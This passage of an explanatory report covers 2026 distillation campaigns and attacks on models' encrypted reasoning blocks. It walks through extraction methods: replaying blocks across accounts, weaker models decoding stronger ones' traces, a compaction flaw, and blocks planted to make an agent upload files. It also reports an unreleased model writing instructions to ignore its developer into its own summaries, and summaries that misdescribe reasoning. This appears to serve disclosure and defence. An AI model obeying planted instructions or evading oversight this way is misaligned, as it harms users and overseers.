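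A matching length is decent evidence of a copy on the open models. Figures that Qu and colleagues give for all their test questions imply that, among extracted texts of about the right length, roughly 97% were near-verbatim for DeepSeek, 92% for GLM and 78% for Qwen. On the closed models, the extracted text came within 10% of the reported length for between 19% and 37% of questions on the Gemini models, and for 10% and 17% on the two Claude models. (The researchers had to estimate the length of the extracted text with another company's tokenizer, which may account for some of the mismatches.)

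Multiplying these percentages together would not give a reliable success rate for Gemini. The share of right-length texts that were real copies varies by almost 20 points across three open models. The closed models received different instructions and may have more training in refusing such requests, and nobody outside the companies knows whether that training makes a model more likely to produce a decoy of plausible length.

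Qu and colleagues also checked the extracted texts against the summaries that the companies provide. Texts of roughly the right length supported between 85% and 99% of the claims in the summaries, depending on the model. This rules out reasoning about some other problem, but the texts could still be new solutions to the same problem. A new solution would probably support most of the same claims, just as the steps in Lu and colleagues' experiment matched across separate runs.

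The researchers treat the style of the extracted texts as some evidence that they are real reasoning traces. Gemini 3.5's text on a chemistry question includes an imaginary Google search, then switches into Chinese as the model tries to remember a university textbook. These would be strange details to invent for a user who asked for reasoning, so they make the text more believable as a trace. They don't show that it is the trace for this question, because models have learned from a great deal of published reasoning and could imitate its style. The reconstructed trace described earlier also contained hesitations that its writer had no evidence for.

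Lu and colleagues' work on Gemini has the same limitation. They write in the main text of their paper that they did not elicit hidden reasoning from closed commercial models, which is hard to reconcile with an appendix in which they collect what they call "visible rationales" from Gemini 3.5 Flash and train a student model on them. Training on the rationales raised the score of the student, Qwen2.5-32B, from 77.9% to 81.9% on MATH500, while training on Gemini's answers alone lowered it to 24.5%. The rationales were clearly useful for training, but without Google's internal traces the researchers could not test whether they were copies of Gemini's hidden reasoning, and they did not claim to.

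The open-model comparisons show that prompting can bring out a hidden trace almost word for word, at least on some models. They also show that several common signs of success are unreliable, because a text can be fluent, follow the right steps and improve a student model trained on it without being a copy of the trace. Asking for the trace can also change the model's final answer, which matched the answer from an ordinary run 84% to 93% of the time in the EchoCoT experiments.

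None of this shows what the senders of the 100,000 prompts obtained. The zeros in the table suggest that they got few faithful copies if they used a plain request, but they could have collected thousands before Google reacted if they had found something closer to EchoCoT. Google is much better placed to find out, because it can compare the replies it sent with the traces behind them if it kept both. The share that matched would be a better measure of what the senders obtained than the number of prompts.

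## The distillation campaigns against Claude

On February 23, 2026, eleven days after Google reported the campaign against Gemini, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 700 per account. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, and it said the companies got around this by using proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell access to them.

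### Volume and interest in reasoning

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning on many kinds of task, grading of answers, inoffensive versions of politically sensitive queries |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, use of tools; in a later phase, reasoning traces |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

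MiniMax accounted for nearly 80% of the exchanges, but Anthropic does not list reasoning traces among MiniMax's targets. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1%, but it had Claude write out reasoning step by step. Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces only later in its campaign, and Anthropic does not say how many of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges were part of that effort.

Exchange counts are also a poor way to compare the campaigns. A coding agent typically sends the model a new request each time a tool returns a result, so repairing one program might take 50 exchanges, while getting a worked solution to a math problem might take one. With those hypothetical figures, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would cover 260,000 coding jobs, while DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have produced 150,000 worked solutions.

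DeepSeek used only some of its exchanges with Claude to collect reasoning. In others, Claude graded answers against a list of criteria, which produces scores for reinforcement learning. In still others, it rewrote questions about dissidents or party leaders, probably so that DeepSeek could train its own models to avoid such subjects. Anthropic doesn't say how many exchanges were of each kind, so DeepSeek may have obtained far fewer than 150,000 reasoning texts.

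### Reasoning written after the answer

DeepSeek's prompts gave Claude a completed response and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it. Claude doesn't need access to a hidden trace to write this kind of after-the-fact rationale, and could do the same for another model's answer. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* nevertheless describes the technique as a way of extracting hidden chain-of-thought.

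Such text can still be useful for training, because supervised fine-tuning doesn't check whether an example matches what happened inside Claude. The company can also put the rationale before the answer, even though Claude wrote the answer first. The student model then learns to write the steps first, which gives it intermediate results to use on new problems.

For instance, the earlier rationale that factored 1071 and 462 into primes is an inaccurate account of how the model reached 21, but the method is sound and a student could learn it. The company can also discard any rationale attached to a wrong answer.

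Writing the reasoning backwards from the answer has drawbacks. A model given the answer doesn't have to work through dead ends to reach it, so the student sees fewer examples of noticing a mistake and recovering from it. The rationale may also contain a lucky choice that makes sense only to someone who knows the answer. Lu and colleagues had mixed results with reconstructed traces, which a second model also writes after being given the answer. Their results suggest that how much these drawbacks matter depends on the test.

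Anthropic can't easily tell DeepSeek's requests from ordinary ones, because people often ask for explanations of finished answers. A student who wants to know why the answer is 21 makes much the same request as DeepSeek did.

### How harmless prompts add up

Anthropic illustrates the problem with a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst, draw insights from real data and support them with "complete and transparent reasoning". A consultant might use this prompt for ordinary work, but it becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

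Repetitive prompts alone don't prove distillation, because a software company whose product wraps every customer's question in the same instructions also sends thousands of similar prompts. But the company would normally send them from its own account, during its customers' working hours, and on whatever subjects they bring up. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, showed identical patterns of use and coordinated their timing, apparently to spread the load and avoid detection. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for supposedly unrelated accounts to do this.

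The proxy services make such patterns harder to see. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

Finding a coordinated group of accounts doesn't reveal who is behind it. Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with "high confidence", using internet addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from industry partners that had seen the same activity. Shared accounts and addresses may identify only the proxy service, since several companies can rent the same one. Anthropic later found that some accounts Alibaba was using also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

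The evidence about individuals is stronger. Anthropic says it used metadata to identify specific researchers at DeepSeek, and that metadata also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it compared the campaign's timing with the company's public product plans. It also saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. The switch suggests MiniMax was following Anthropic's releases closely, but it does little to identify the sender, because many ordinary customers also switch to a new model on its first day. Anthropic published none of the underlying records.

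### Seven companies by September

On September 10, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted campaigns by seven China-based developers since February. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) names Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax, and gives counts for the first five. The daily averages below assume that "between May and July" covers all three months.

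| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate is more than three times as high. Even the daily rates may not be representative, because Anthropic doesn't explain why it chose these periods and may have picked an unusually busy fortnight for DeepSeek.

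Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured, and it sought Claude's reasoning. Alibaba added a fixed prompt to each request, making Claude write out its reasoning in the reply before answering. It then used the replies to fine-tune three versions of its Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool.

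Anthropic describes the material Alibaba collected as chain-of-thought transcripts. But it has not published a comparison between these transcripts and Claude's hidden reasoning traces, so some of the transcripts may be newly written solutions rather than copies of those traces.

Zhipu used a large share of its traffic to have Claude clean up traces that Zhipu had already captured, so that they could be used for training. These exchanges extracted no new reasoning. Anthropic counted 770,609 of them in ten days, but the number of stolen traces could be very different.

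One company, which Anthropic does not name, tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for bringing out Claude's reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the company then ran a larger campaign with the techniques that worked. A filter that looks for repeated wording might catch Alibaba's fixed prompt but miss these varied requests.

Moonshot silently forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude and displayed Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model. Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training, and also recovered hidden traces by replaying encrypted reasoning blocks in new sessions.

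Relayed requests are hard to detect from traffic patterns. Moonshot's accounts averaged about six requests a day each, compared with Alibaba's 850 at its peak, and the requests came from people doing real work, so neither the volume per account nor the wording has to look unusual. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had also relayed requests from selected customers who used its models through certain coding tools.

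The customers had no say in this, and at least two unwittingly sent their material to an American company. One, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked Kimi to analyse surveillance-camera data about a single person. The other, an engineer at a state-owned company, gave Kimi internal code and working credentials.

SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' services. Anthropic's counts would not include that kind of distillation, because the original users may have been ordinary customers. According to Anthropic, MiniMax ran its own proxy service through a shell company, offering access to Claude and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's.

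Some of these claims concern events on other companies' computers. For example, Anthropic reports that DeepSeek's software checked incoming requests for signs of particular coding tools, but doesn't explain how it knows. Anthropic may have learned such details from code in the companies' prompts, since SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and Alibaba used it to develop its internal infrastructure. That code would be much better evidence than traffic patterns, though outsiders can't check either.

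### The US government's accusations

The White House made its own accusation against China on April 23, 2026. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, sent federal agencies a memorandum about campaigns to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and the use of jailbreaks to expose proprietary information, ASIS International reported in *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The memorandum named no companies, according to Defense One (2026). The Chinese embassy called the claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

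A State Department cable soon named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies that Anthropic had accused in February, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. The day before the memorandum, a House committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the administration's plan would frighten Chinese developers.

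In July, Kratsios alleged that Moonshot's new Kimi K3 was distilled from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful public model at the time (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers objected that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Those innovations don't rule out distillation, since a company can do original engineering and also train on another model's outputs, but it was up to Kratsios to support the charge.

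On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models, and list the models each company targeted. They infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". That inference is weak, because the amount of text the companies collected doesn't show how much it improved their models.

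Some of the advisory's details are also hard to reconcile. It says that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. These include Claude 3.7, released a month after R1, and GPT-5, released in August 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3. The models they list for Moonshot include gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download.

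The advisory repeats the July claim that Moonshot trained K3 on data from Fable 5. Anthropic, which has the logs, published its own account two days later and did not repeat the claim. Its section on Moonshot mentions Opus, a different line of Claude models. It names Zhipu as the company that targeted Fable, and says Zhipu gave up when the model's cybersecurity safeguards got in the way. Anthropic may have left something out, but its public account does not support the government's best-known example.

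The advisory is also not fully independent of Anthropic. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises the advisory's later pages, which include DeepSeek's requests for step-by-step reasoning and MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Anthropic had published both details in February. The agencies may have confirmed them separately, but repeating them in the advisory does not in itself corroborate them.

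The agencies say the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that the agencies offer no direct evidence of state direction, which would involve much more than awareness.

To counter distillation, the agencies advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. They also suggest quietly giving suspected distillers altered or less detailed answers. A distiller who doesn't know about the change can't easily work around it. But The Next Web points out that an ordinary customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to find out. This is a particular problem for researchers who measure what models can do, though the agencies recommend telling them.

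### Is distillation theft?

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory as groundless. It argued that distillation "is a common practice", including in the United States, and that the accusations reflect American "anxiety and double standards", according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the US used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The Next Web reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. But Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

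Distillation is common, as the ministry says, and Anthropic and the US agencies agree. Anthropic noted in its February report that developers routinely distil their own models into smaller ones. The dispute is over permission and how the companies got access.

A company that opens an account in its own name, pays its bills and trains a model on the answers may have broken its contract. OpenAI's terms, for example, generally prohibit using outputs to build competing products. Whether the company has stolen anything is much less clear. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters article from November 2026, states that distillation is not illegal. When US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July, he limited them to attacks that "cross the line into IP theft", but did not say where that line is. That same month, Chinese officials told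 their American counterparts that they were open to acting on intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

Anthropic alleges that the proxy services used fake identities, stolen credit cards, and API keys stolen from legitimate customers. If so, there was fraud and theft even if distillation itself is permissible, and the victims include the owners of the cards and keys. The developers may or may not have known how the proxy services got their accounts. Relaying customers' private data to a foreign company without telling them would also be wrong, even if nobody trained a model on it.

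The charge of double standards has some force. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that American developers face lawsuits from authors, artists and news organisations for allegedly training on copyrighted work without permission. A company that defends its own training on other people's books needs to explain why training on its model's answers is theft. It could reasonably point out that its customers accept a contract, while readers of a book usually don't, but this supports a claim for breach of contract better than a claim of theft. Even if Anthropic is being hypocritical, that doesn't show that the campaigns didn't happen.

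Another objection is that Anthropic is protecting its market. When the company accused Alibaba in a letter in June, Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported his remarks in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Tian is connected to the dispute through SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused too.

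Anthropic has interests at stake beyond losing customers. It has long supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and it argued in its February report that distillation strengthens the case for them. It also claimed there that the accused companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but gave no measurements. The counts of exchanges and the attributions deserve more trust than that claim, because Anthropic can see its own traffic more directly than its rivals' training runs.

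Some evidence comes from outside the American companies. For the article in The Straits Times, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which show Chinese companies and universities using OpenAI's models and other American tools to produce training data for Qwen and other systems. This makes the general accusation more believable, but does not confirm the fraudulent accounts or any of Anthropic's totals. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on September 30 that OpenAI had made its own accusation against Moonshot. That accusation adds a second company's records, though OpenAI has much the same interests as Anthropic.

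Anthropic also evaluates its own defences. In October, its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed, on "early evidence", that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that Anthropic reported a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate refers to requests, up to 1,000 in every million legitimate ones could still be blocked. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that the results rest on internal evaluations, and that Anthropic now charges for some blocked requests, even when the customer has done nothing wrong. But Anthropic also says it gave up trillions of tokens of paid traffic to fight distillation, which it would have had little reason to do if it had invented the problem to look good.

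Even a real fall in harvesting from Claude might not mean that distillation had fallen overall. Later in October, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*. International Business Times UK adds that The Information's sources said Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the companies towards OpenAI, but notes that nobody has published server logs or training data to support the allegation.

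## Encrypted reasoning blocks and the attacks on them in 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all send customers' software encrypted blocks containing copies of their models' hidden reasoning traces. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of replaying these blocks in new sessions. During 2026, academics and a security firm got models to write out the blocks' contents, and people using thousands of accounts tried to do the same with OpenAI's models, all without breaking the encryption.

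### Why customers hold a trace they can't read

A language model carries nothing over from one request to the next, so anything it needs has to be in its input. Suppose a travel app uses a reasoning model to decide whether its user should pack an umbrella. The model reasons that the answer depends on the weather in two cities, and requests both forecasts from the app. When the app sends them, the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue from where it stopped. The company running the model typically encrypts that reasoning and sends it to the app as a block, though it could keep the reasoning on its own servers. The app sends the block back with the forecasts, and the company decrypts it.

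This saves the company the cost of storing traces, and it suits customers who don't want the company to keep their data. Encryption also stops customers and rivals from reading the trace. Panfilov and colleagues explain that the block protects the trace from changes as well. If customers could edit it, one might add a line like "I have confirmed that this user is an administrator", and the model might treat that as its own earlier conclusion.

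The companies had not published details of their encryption by July 2026, so outsiders had to infer how it works. In *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green observed that the blocks got longer when a model thought for longer, and that changing any of the encrypted text made the server return an error. Both observations fit a standard technique called authenticated encryption, which attaches a check value to the encrypted text. In simplified form, the server computes the check value *t* from a secret key *k* and the encrypted text *c*:

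*t* = F(*k*, *c*)

When the block comes back, the server recomputes *t*. If someone has changed the text, the values won't match, and nobody can compute a new matching value without the key.

A matching value is strong evidence that the company made the block and that nobody has altered it. It doesn't show that the block is being used in the conversation or account it came from, because the calculation includes neither. Some blocks may carry the name of the model that wrote the trace, but this only helps if the server doesn't pass them to other models.

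### What Green found in May

Green noticed the blocks when an error message about one interrupted his setup of a software agent. He spent a weekend testing them and published his results on May 29, 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted unaltered blocks in new sessions and from different accounts. OpenAI also accepted them across models, while Anthropic's models were more restrictive.

Green inferred that each company probably encrypts all its customers' reasoning with a single key. If so, anyone who stole the key could read every block they obtained, including blocks from customers who had chosen not to let the company retain their data. But his experiments are better evidence of a missing check on who sent the request than of a single key. A server with a separate key for each customer would also accept a block from the wrong account if it looked up the block's key without making that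 check.

The server might also accept a block that the model never uses. Most of Green's replays had no visible effect. But in one test, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number, and Green sent the block from that session to a new session on another account. The same number appeared in the output without any prompting, so the model must have read the block.

He could not turn this into a reliable attack. When he told a model to think about a secret without revealing it, and then tried to extract it in a second session, the model mostly followed the original instruction. He suspected some phrasing would work but could not find it.

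The length of the blocks revealed more. Green put a secret number in a model's instructions and got the model to think for a long or short time depending on one of the number's binary digits. The visible reply was the same either way, but he could tell the digit from the size of the block. He tested this on an eight-digit binary number, with ten trials per digit, and found a very similar signal in the model's response time. Better encryption would not fix this leak, because the leak comes from the amount of thinking, not the text in the block.

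Green hoped to use the same trick on the secret instructions that he assumed OpenAI and Anthropic give their models. The models answered that they had such instructions and generated plausible but false ones when he pressed them, but he concluded that the versions he was using had none. Anyone who claims to have extracted a hidden trace from a closed model has to rule out the same kind of fabrication.

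Green reported his findings to both companies. OpenAI told him it could not reproduce them, and he then sent scripts, but they arrived too late. Anthropic saw no security implications in the replays or in the leak through length, but said it might warn developers in its documentation. Green thought this was fair, but still advised both companies to make blocks unusable in other sessions and accounts.

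### The July campaign against OpenAI

On July 1, about a month after Green's post, OpenAI began to see a coordinated attempt to extract its models' reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, states that the operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning where the operators could see it. According to OpenAI, nobody cracked its encryption, broke into a database or directly accessed users' conversations.

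The surge of 16,000 requests came from more than 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. Each user sent about four requests on average over the two days, far too few for a per-account limit to have stopped them. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI then traced related prompts to a cluster of more than 15,000 users and had fully disrupted this activity by July 28.

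One method OpenAI saw was to take an encrypted block from one conversation, put it into another, and ask the model there to write out the reasoning in plain text. Green had been looking for a way to do this in May. The timing fits both the possibility that the operators got the idea from him and the possibility that they worked it out themselves.

The 16,000 requests are weak evidence of how many traces the operators extracted. OpenAI described them as attempts that were "not necessarily successful", and Tom's Hardware points out that the company gave no success rate and did not name the targeted models. Replaying blocks was also only one of the methods, so 16,000 is not the number of replayed blocks.

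OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to "individuals associated with" Moonshot, which could mean employees following instructions or people with a looser connection. It was not sure that a single actor was behind all of the activity, and it did not say how many of the users it had linked to Moonshot. Anthropic's separate accusation that Moonshot replayed Claude's blocks makes the attribution more believable.

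### Using a weaker model to read a stronger one's trace

Panfilov and colleagues built on Green's work with their own tests in early July. They used two models to get past the obstacle that had stopped him. Companies train their most capable models hardest to refuse requests for hidden reasoning, and often give their smaller, cheaper models less of this training. The researchers sent a block produced by a strong model to a weaker model from the same company and got the weaker model to write out the trace. The strong model was never asked to reveal its reasoning, so its refusal training made no difference.

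The attack worked against models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One fixed request was enough in the tests on Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's required different wordings and repeated attempts. Fable 5 was an exception, because none of the other Claude models tested could use its reasoning blocks. If Anthropic restricted those blocks deliberately, it already had a way to prevent the attack on its other models.

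The attack was also cheap. The researchers estimated that decoding 10,000 traces of 12,000 tokens each would cost about $720, or roughly 7 cents per trace. That excludes the cost of generating the traces with a strong model, but an attacker could avoid that cost by collecting blocks that other people had posted online. The company would then see no suspicious requests to its strongest model.

### How accurate were the copies?

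Panfilov and colleagues could not compare the text of the decoded traces with the originals, so they compared the lengths. The companies report the number of hidden tokens with each reply, and the researchers assumed these counts were exact. They gave the models 120 competitive programming problems from Codeforces and decoded the resulting blocks. They then fed each decoded trace back to the model that had written the original, so that the company's own system would count its tokens.

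The two counts were close for most of the problems. In the EchoCoT experiments on Gemini and Claude, a close match might have meant only that the model had solved the problem a second time. That explanation is much less plausible in the paper's demonstration, because the weaker model received the block without the question and had nothing to solve unless it could read the trace.

But a matching token count doesn't show that the wording is right. In the invented trace about 1071 and 462, the model tries 3 × 462 = 1386 and finds it too big. A copy that replaced this slip with a correct step of the same length would still match the count, but the mistake would be missing. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot verify every token. Their "faithfulness" measure concerns how well the extracted reasoning matches the original trace, not whether the original trace reflects what produced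 the answer.

Their work on public logs is better evidence that the copies were accurate, at least in places. Developers often publish complete logs of their coding-agent sessions, including the encrypted blocks. The researchers collected 6,708 such sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face, which host shared code and data, and decoded 315,320 blocks.

The 704 private items recovered from real users' sessions included 126 credentials: 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys. Only 64 of the 704 items were missing from the visible part of the session, so at least 62 of the credentials also appeared there. A key is typically a long random string, so a model that had only the block to work from could not have guessed it.

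The 64 missing items are harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that some came from a memory feature that brings in information from outside the session, and that others stayed in the block after the user removed them from the visible text. Some may also have been invented, like the secret instructions Green's models made up. A second model judged which items were private, and the researchers deleted the secrets after counting them.

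### Private data in published sessions

Only 1,028 of the 315,320 blocks (0.3%) contained private data. Sessions had 47 blocks on average, so the share with at least one leak was much higher, at 4.9% (328 of 6,708). Much of the personal information came from test runs in which researchers had given an agent a fictional person's passport and payment details. The 4.9% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the risk for an ordinary developer who publishes a log.

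Trying to clean up a session was a common cause of leaks. In one case, a user wanted an agent running GPT-5.2 Codex to prepare code for publication on GitHub, and the model listed the API keys it had to remove in its hidden reasoning. A user who deleted every key from the visible text and then published the log would still publish the keys inside the encrypted block, where software that searches logs for passwords can't find them. The only safe option is to delete the blocks, as Panfilov and colleagues advise for anyone who publishes logs from sessions with private data.

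The study covered only logs that people had chosen to make public. Private logs probably contain more secrets, since people are less careful with records they don't expect to share. The encrypted reasoning blocks in them would be at risk if someone stole the logs or a company's staff shared them.

### Harmful text and planted instructions

A hidden trace may also contain material that the model leaves out of its answer. The researchers took a car-theft request from a standard set of harmful prompts and reworded it so that Claude Opus 4.8 would reason about the subject but answer only with advice for manufacturers. The answer was harmless, but the decoded trace discussed particular makes of car and ways to steal them.

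This information is easy to find elsewhere, so the experiment shows a possible route to harm more than a serious leak. It still gives some support to OpenAI's original argument that traces not trained to follow policy may be unsuitable to show users.

An attacker could also use a block to plant an instruction. The researchers got one model to reason about a supposed rule to back up every presentation to an outside server. They then put the resulting block into another model's conversation and asked for a script to add a thank-you slide to a presentation. The script added the slide and also uploaded the file to the attacker's address.

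The integrity check could not prevent this, because one of the company's own models had written the reasoning and nobody had altered it. Someone who downloaded a published session and resumed it might run a planted instruction without seeing it. In a second demonstration, the researchers added such a block near the end of a long automated research session. When they continued the session, the model kept a file of notes on its methods and uploaded it after every change.

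### Summaries that misdescribe the reasoning

The researchers compared the decoded traces with the summaries that customers receive and found that a considerable number of the summaries were misleading. In one summary, of Opus 4.8's work on a geometry problem from the 2025 AIME, the model applies the law of cosines, notices a pattern in the triangles and sets up coordinates. In the decoded trace, it recognises the problem and gives the correct answer, 60, before doing any working. The model had apparently recalled the answer, but a customer who read only the summary would think it had derived it.

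This is one example, and the researchers did not report how often summaries are misleading. The example also depends on the decoding being accurate about what came first. Still, Li and colleagues had warned about this kind of distortion but had not measured it.

Some of the decoded reasoning was barely readable. A trace from GPT-5 begins "We need need comply" and continues in fragments. The weaker model may have garbled the text while copying it, but the decoded trace had the same number of tokens as the original, and other researchers had reported similar language in OpenAI's models. A summary in ordinary English would hide such language from the customer.

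Panfilov and colleagues argue that, if safety were the only concern, companies should let users read the full traces, because many users, rather than a few safety researchers, could then look for problems. They suggest that companies consider removing encryption for older models. Users would presumably catch some problems that companies miss, but the privacy results are a reason to give each customer only their own traces.

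### The August repairs

The researchers told the affected companies about the attack before publishing their paper on August 10, and afterwards found that it no longer worked. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson saying that the company had "begun building short-term mitigations for the replay behaviors". In May, Anthropic had told Green that it saw no security implications in replays. On August 11, Green added a note to his post saying that others had turned his findings into "a real working attack".

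The repairs also prevent outsiders from repeating the token-count experiment, so confidence in its results depends on the researchers' own records.

OpenAI described some of its changes in September. It had closed a pathway that let anyone who had someone else's encrypted reasoning replay it and recover the contents. According to Tom's Hardware, it had also added checks that detect and hold back output that might expose reasoning, and strengthened the barriers between users, workspaces, organisations and model families. It still had to extend these protections to versions of its models that other companies host.

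The most direct repair would be to include the context in the check value. If *a* is the account and *h* is the conversation so far, the calculation becomes:

*t* = F(*k*, *c*, *a*, *h*)

Panfilov and colleagues propose binding each encrypted reasoning block to its account and conversation, so that the server rejects a block sent from a different account or after a different conversation. They also suggest that servers could refuse to give one model's blocks to another, or could store the traces and send customers only a reference number.

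Each of these repairs would make the service less flexible or more expensive. Customers sometimes edit earlier messages or cut old ones to save money, and binding the block to the exact conversation would make the reasoning unusable after such a change. Strictly separating models would cause a similar problem when a customer switches to a cheaper model halfway through a task. Storing the traces would cost the company more and make its service more complicated to run.

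Binding also does not stop someone who stays in the original conversation. The model has to be able to read its earlier reasoning to use it, so that person can still try to get the model to repeat it. EchoCoT relies on this. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call encrypted reasoning at most "semi-hidden" unless the model can resist every attempt to extract it.

### The compaction flaw

OpenAI's August repairs left a gap in a feature called compaction. When a conversation gets too long, a model condenses it, and OpenAI returns the condensed version to the customer as another encrypted item. The security firm Xint found in August that it could use compaction to access hidden reasoning. Infosecurity Magazine reported this after Xint published its research on October 26.

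The repairs stopped customers from giving one model's reasoning block to a different model. But compaction ran on the same model that had produced the reasoning, so the new restriction did not apply. The compressed conversation then contained the reasoning, and the customer could give it to an older model and ask that model to repeat its contents. Xint recovered reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol this way and said the attack worked at every reasoning-effort setting it tested. It did not report training another model on the results.

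OpenAI fixed the flaw on October 23 and paid Xint $6,000. On September 30, it had said that outside researchers had reported a vulnerability involving compaction and that the attack was real. If it meant Xint's report, the flaw stayed open for 23 days after OpenAI publicly confirmed it.

Panfilov and colleagues had warned that companies might have to redesign compaction if they tied blocks more tightly to their context. Compaction compresses a conversation so that its information can be carried into another context, so a company has to decide who may read each part next. An encrypted summary can also cause problems without an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI found an unreleased model writing unauthorised instructions into its own compaction summaries in rare cases during training, including one to ignore messages from the developer.

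### OpenAI's tests in November

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17 and published an account of their defences against extraction three days later. The new models tie their reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a customer changes an earlier message, OpenAI discards the reasoning that came after it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*. Older models with weaker safeguards can no longer read the new models' reasoning.

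OpenAI also trained the models to refuse extraction requests, and it uses classifiers to check the input for attacks and the output for leaked reasoning. To test these defenses together, it had six models try to extract reasoning, adapting their attacks to the responses they got. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded.

| Reasoning the attack was after | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
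|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The success rate for extracting earlier reasoning fell by a factor of 270, while the rate for current reasoning fell by a factor of about 25. This difference would be expected if the limits on reusing blocks caused much of the decline. Those limits can keep a model from receiving reasoning from another conversation, but the reasoning for the current request has to be in the model's input, so protecting it depends on refusals and classifiers. But OpenAI changed the model and several safeguards together, so the published figures don't separate the effect of each change.

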